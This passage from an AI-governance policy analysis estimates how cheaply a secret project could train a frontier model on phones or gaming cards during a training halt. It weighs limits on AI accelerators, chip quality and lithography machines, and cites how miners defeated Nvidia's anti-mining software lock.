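| 1.4-fold | 0.9% (76 million devices) | 0.1% (10 million) |
| 3-fold | 0.02% (1.7 million) | 0.00006% (about 5,000) |
| 10-fold | 0.00005% (about 4,000) | Less than one device |

The first row uses the earlier estimate for a world in which all compute growth has stopped. The last result is absurd, which suggests that tenfold gains could not continue for a decade. But even threefold gains would reduce the share more in one year than doubling the hardware would. Plan A's trigger for limiting consumer devices should therefore depend on how much compute training needs as well as how many devices factories make.

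These figures are for a model as good as today's best. If legal projects kept advancing, a model trained on phones would be far behind theirs. Under a long halt, it might be the most capable model anyone had trained since the halt began.

### When would a broad limit add something?

A well-funded secret project would probably buy gaming cards instead of using phones. In 100 days, 600 million ordinary devices, each doing a trillion useful operations a second, would perform about 5 × 10^27 operations, a plausible size for a frontier training run in 2026. An RTX 5090 gaming card working at 40 per cent of its top speed would perform about 7 × 10^20 in that time, so the project would need around 7 million cards to do the same run. At their launch price of $2,000, the cards would cost $14 billion.

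That cost will fall as algorithms and chips improve. Alexander says the price of a given amount of chip performance drops by 30 per cent a year, which is equivalent to a 1.4-fold improvement in price-performance. This is how long it would take for the cards to cost only $1 million:

| Yearly gain in algorithms | If chips keep improving | If price-performance stops improving |
|---|---|---|
| 1.4-fold | 14 years | 28 years |
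| 3-fold | 6.6 years | 8.7 years |

Freezing the whole chip industry would delay advanced AI only about two years longer than limiting AI hardware alone if algorithms improve quickly, but more than 14 years longer if they improve slowly. These times are probably too short, because they don't include electricity or the difficulty of linking thousands of gaming cards. But the comparison should hold roughly, since those problems would exist under either policy.

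A broad limit is therefore most useful when other policies have already slowed progress in algorithms and governments want a halt to last for decades. PauseAI's worry about cheap consumer hardware is more general. In this narrower case, limits on chip quality make more sense than limits on output, because the world already has billions of ordinary devices.

Redesigning gaming cards might be cheaper than freezing the whole industry. Nvidia has removed the fast connection between cards from its recent gaming models. Regulators could ban its return and limit memory as well, though this would also hurt people who edit video or run AI at home. Software locks would be less reliable. In 2021 Nvidia began selling gaming cards that slowed down when they detected cryptocurrency mining, then accidentally released software that disabled the lock on one model. By the following year, miners had found a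 way around the lock on most of the others.

Governments could start by limiting only AI accelerators and watch whether ordinary hardware was becoming a real threat. But they would have to limit lithography machines before it became one, because those limits take about five years to affect the chips people can buy, and the gaming cards sold before then would still work.
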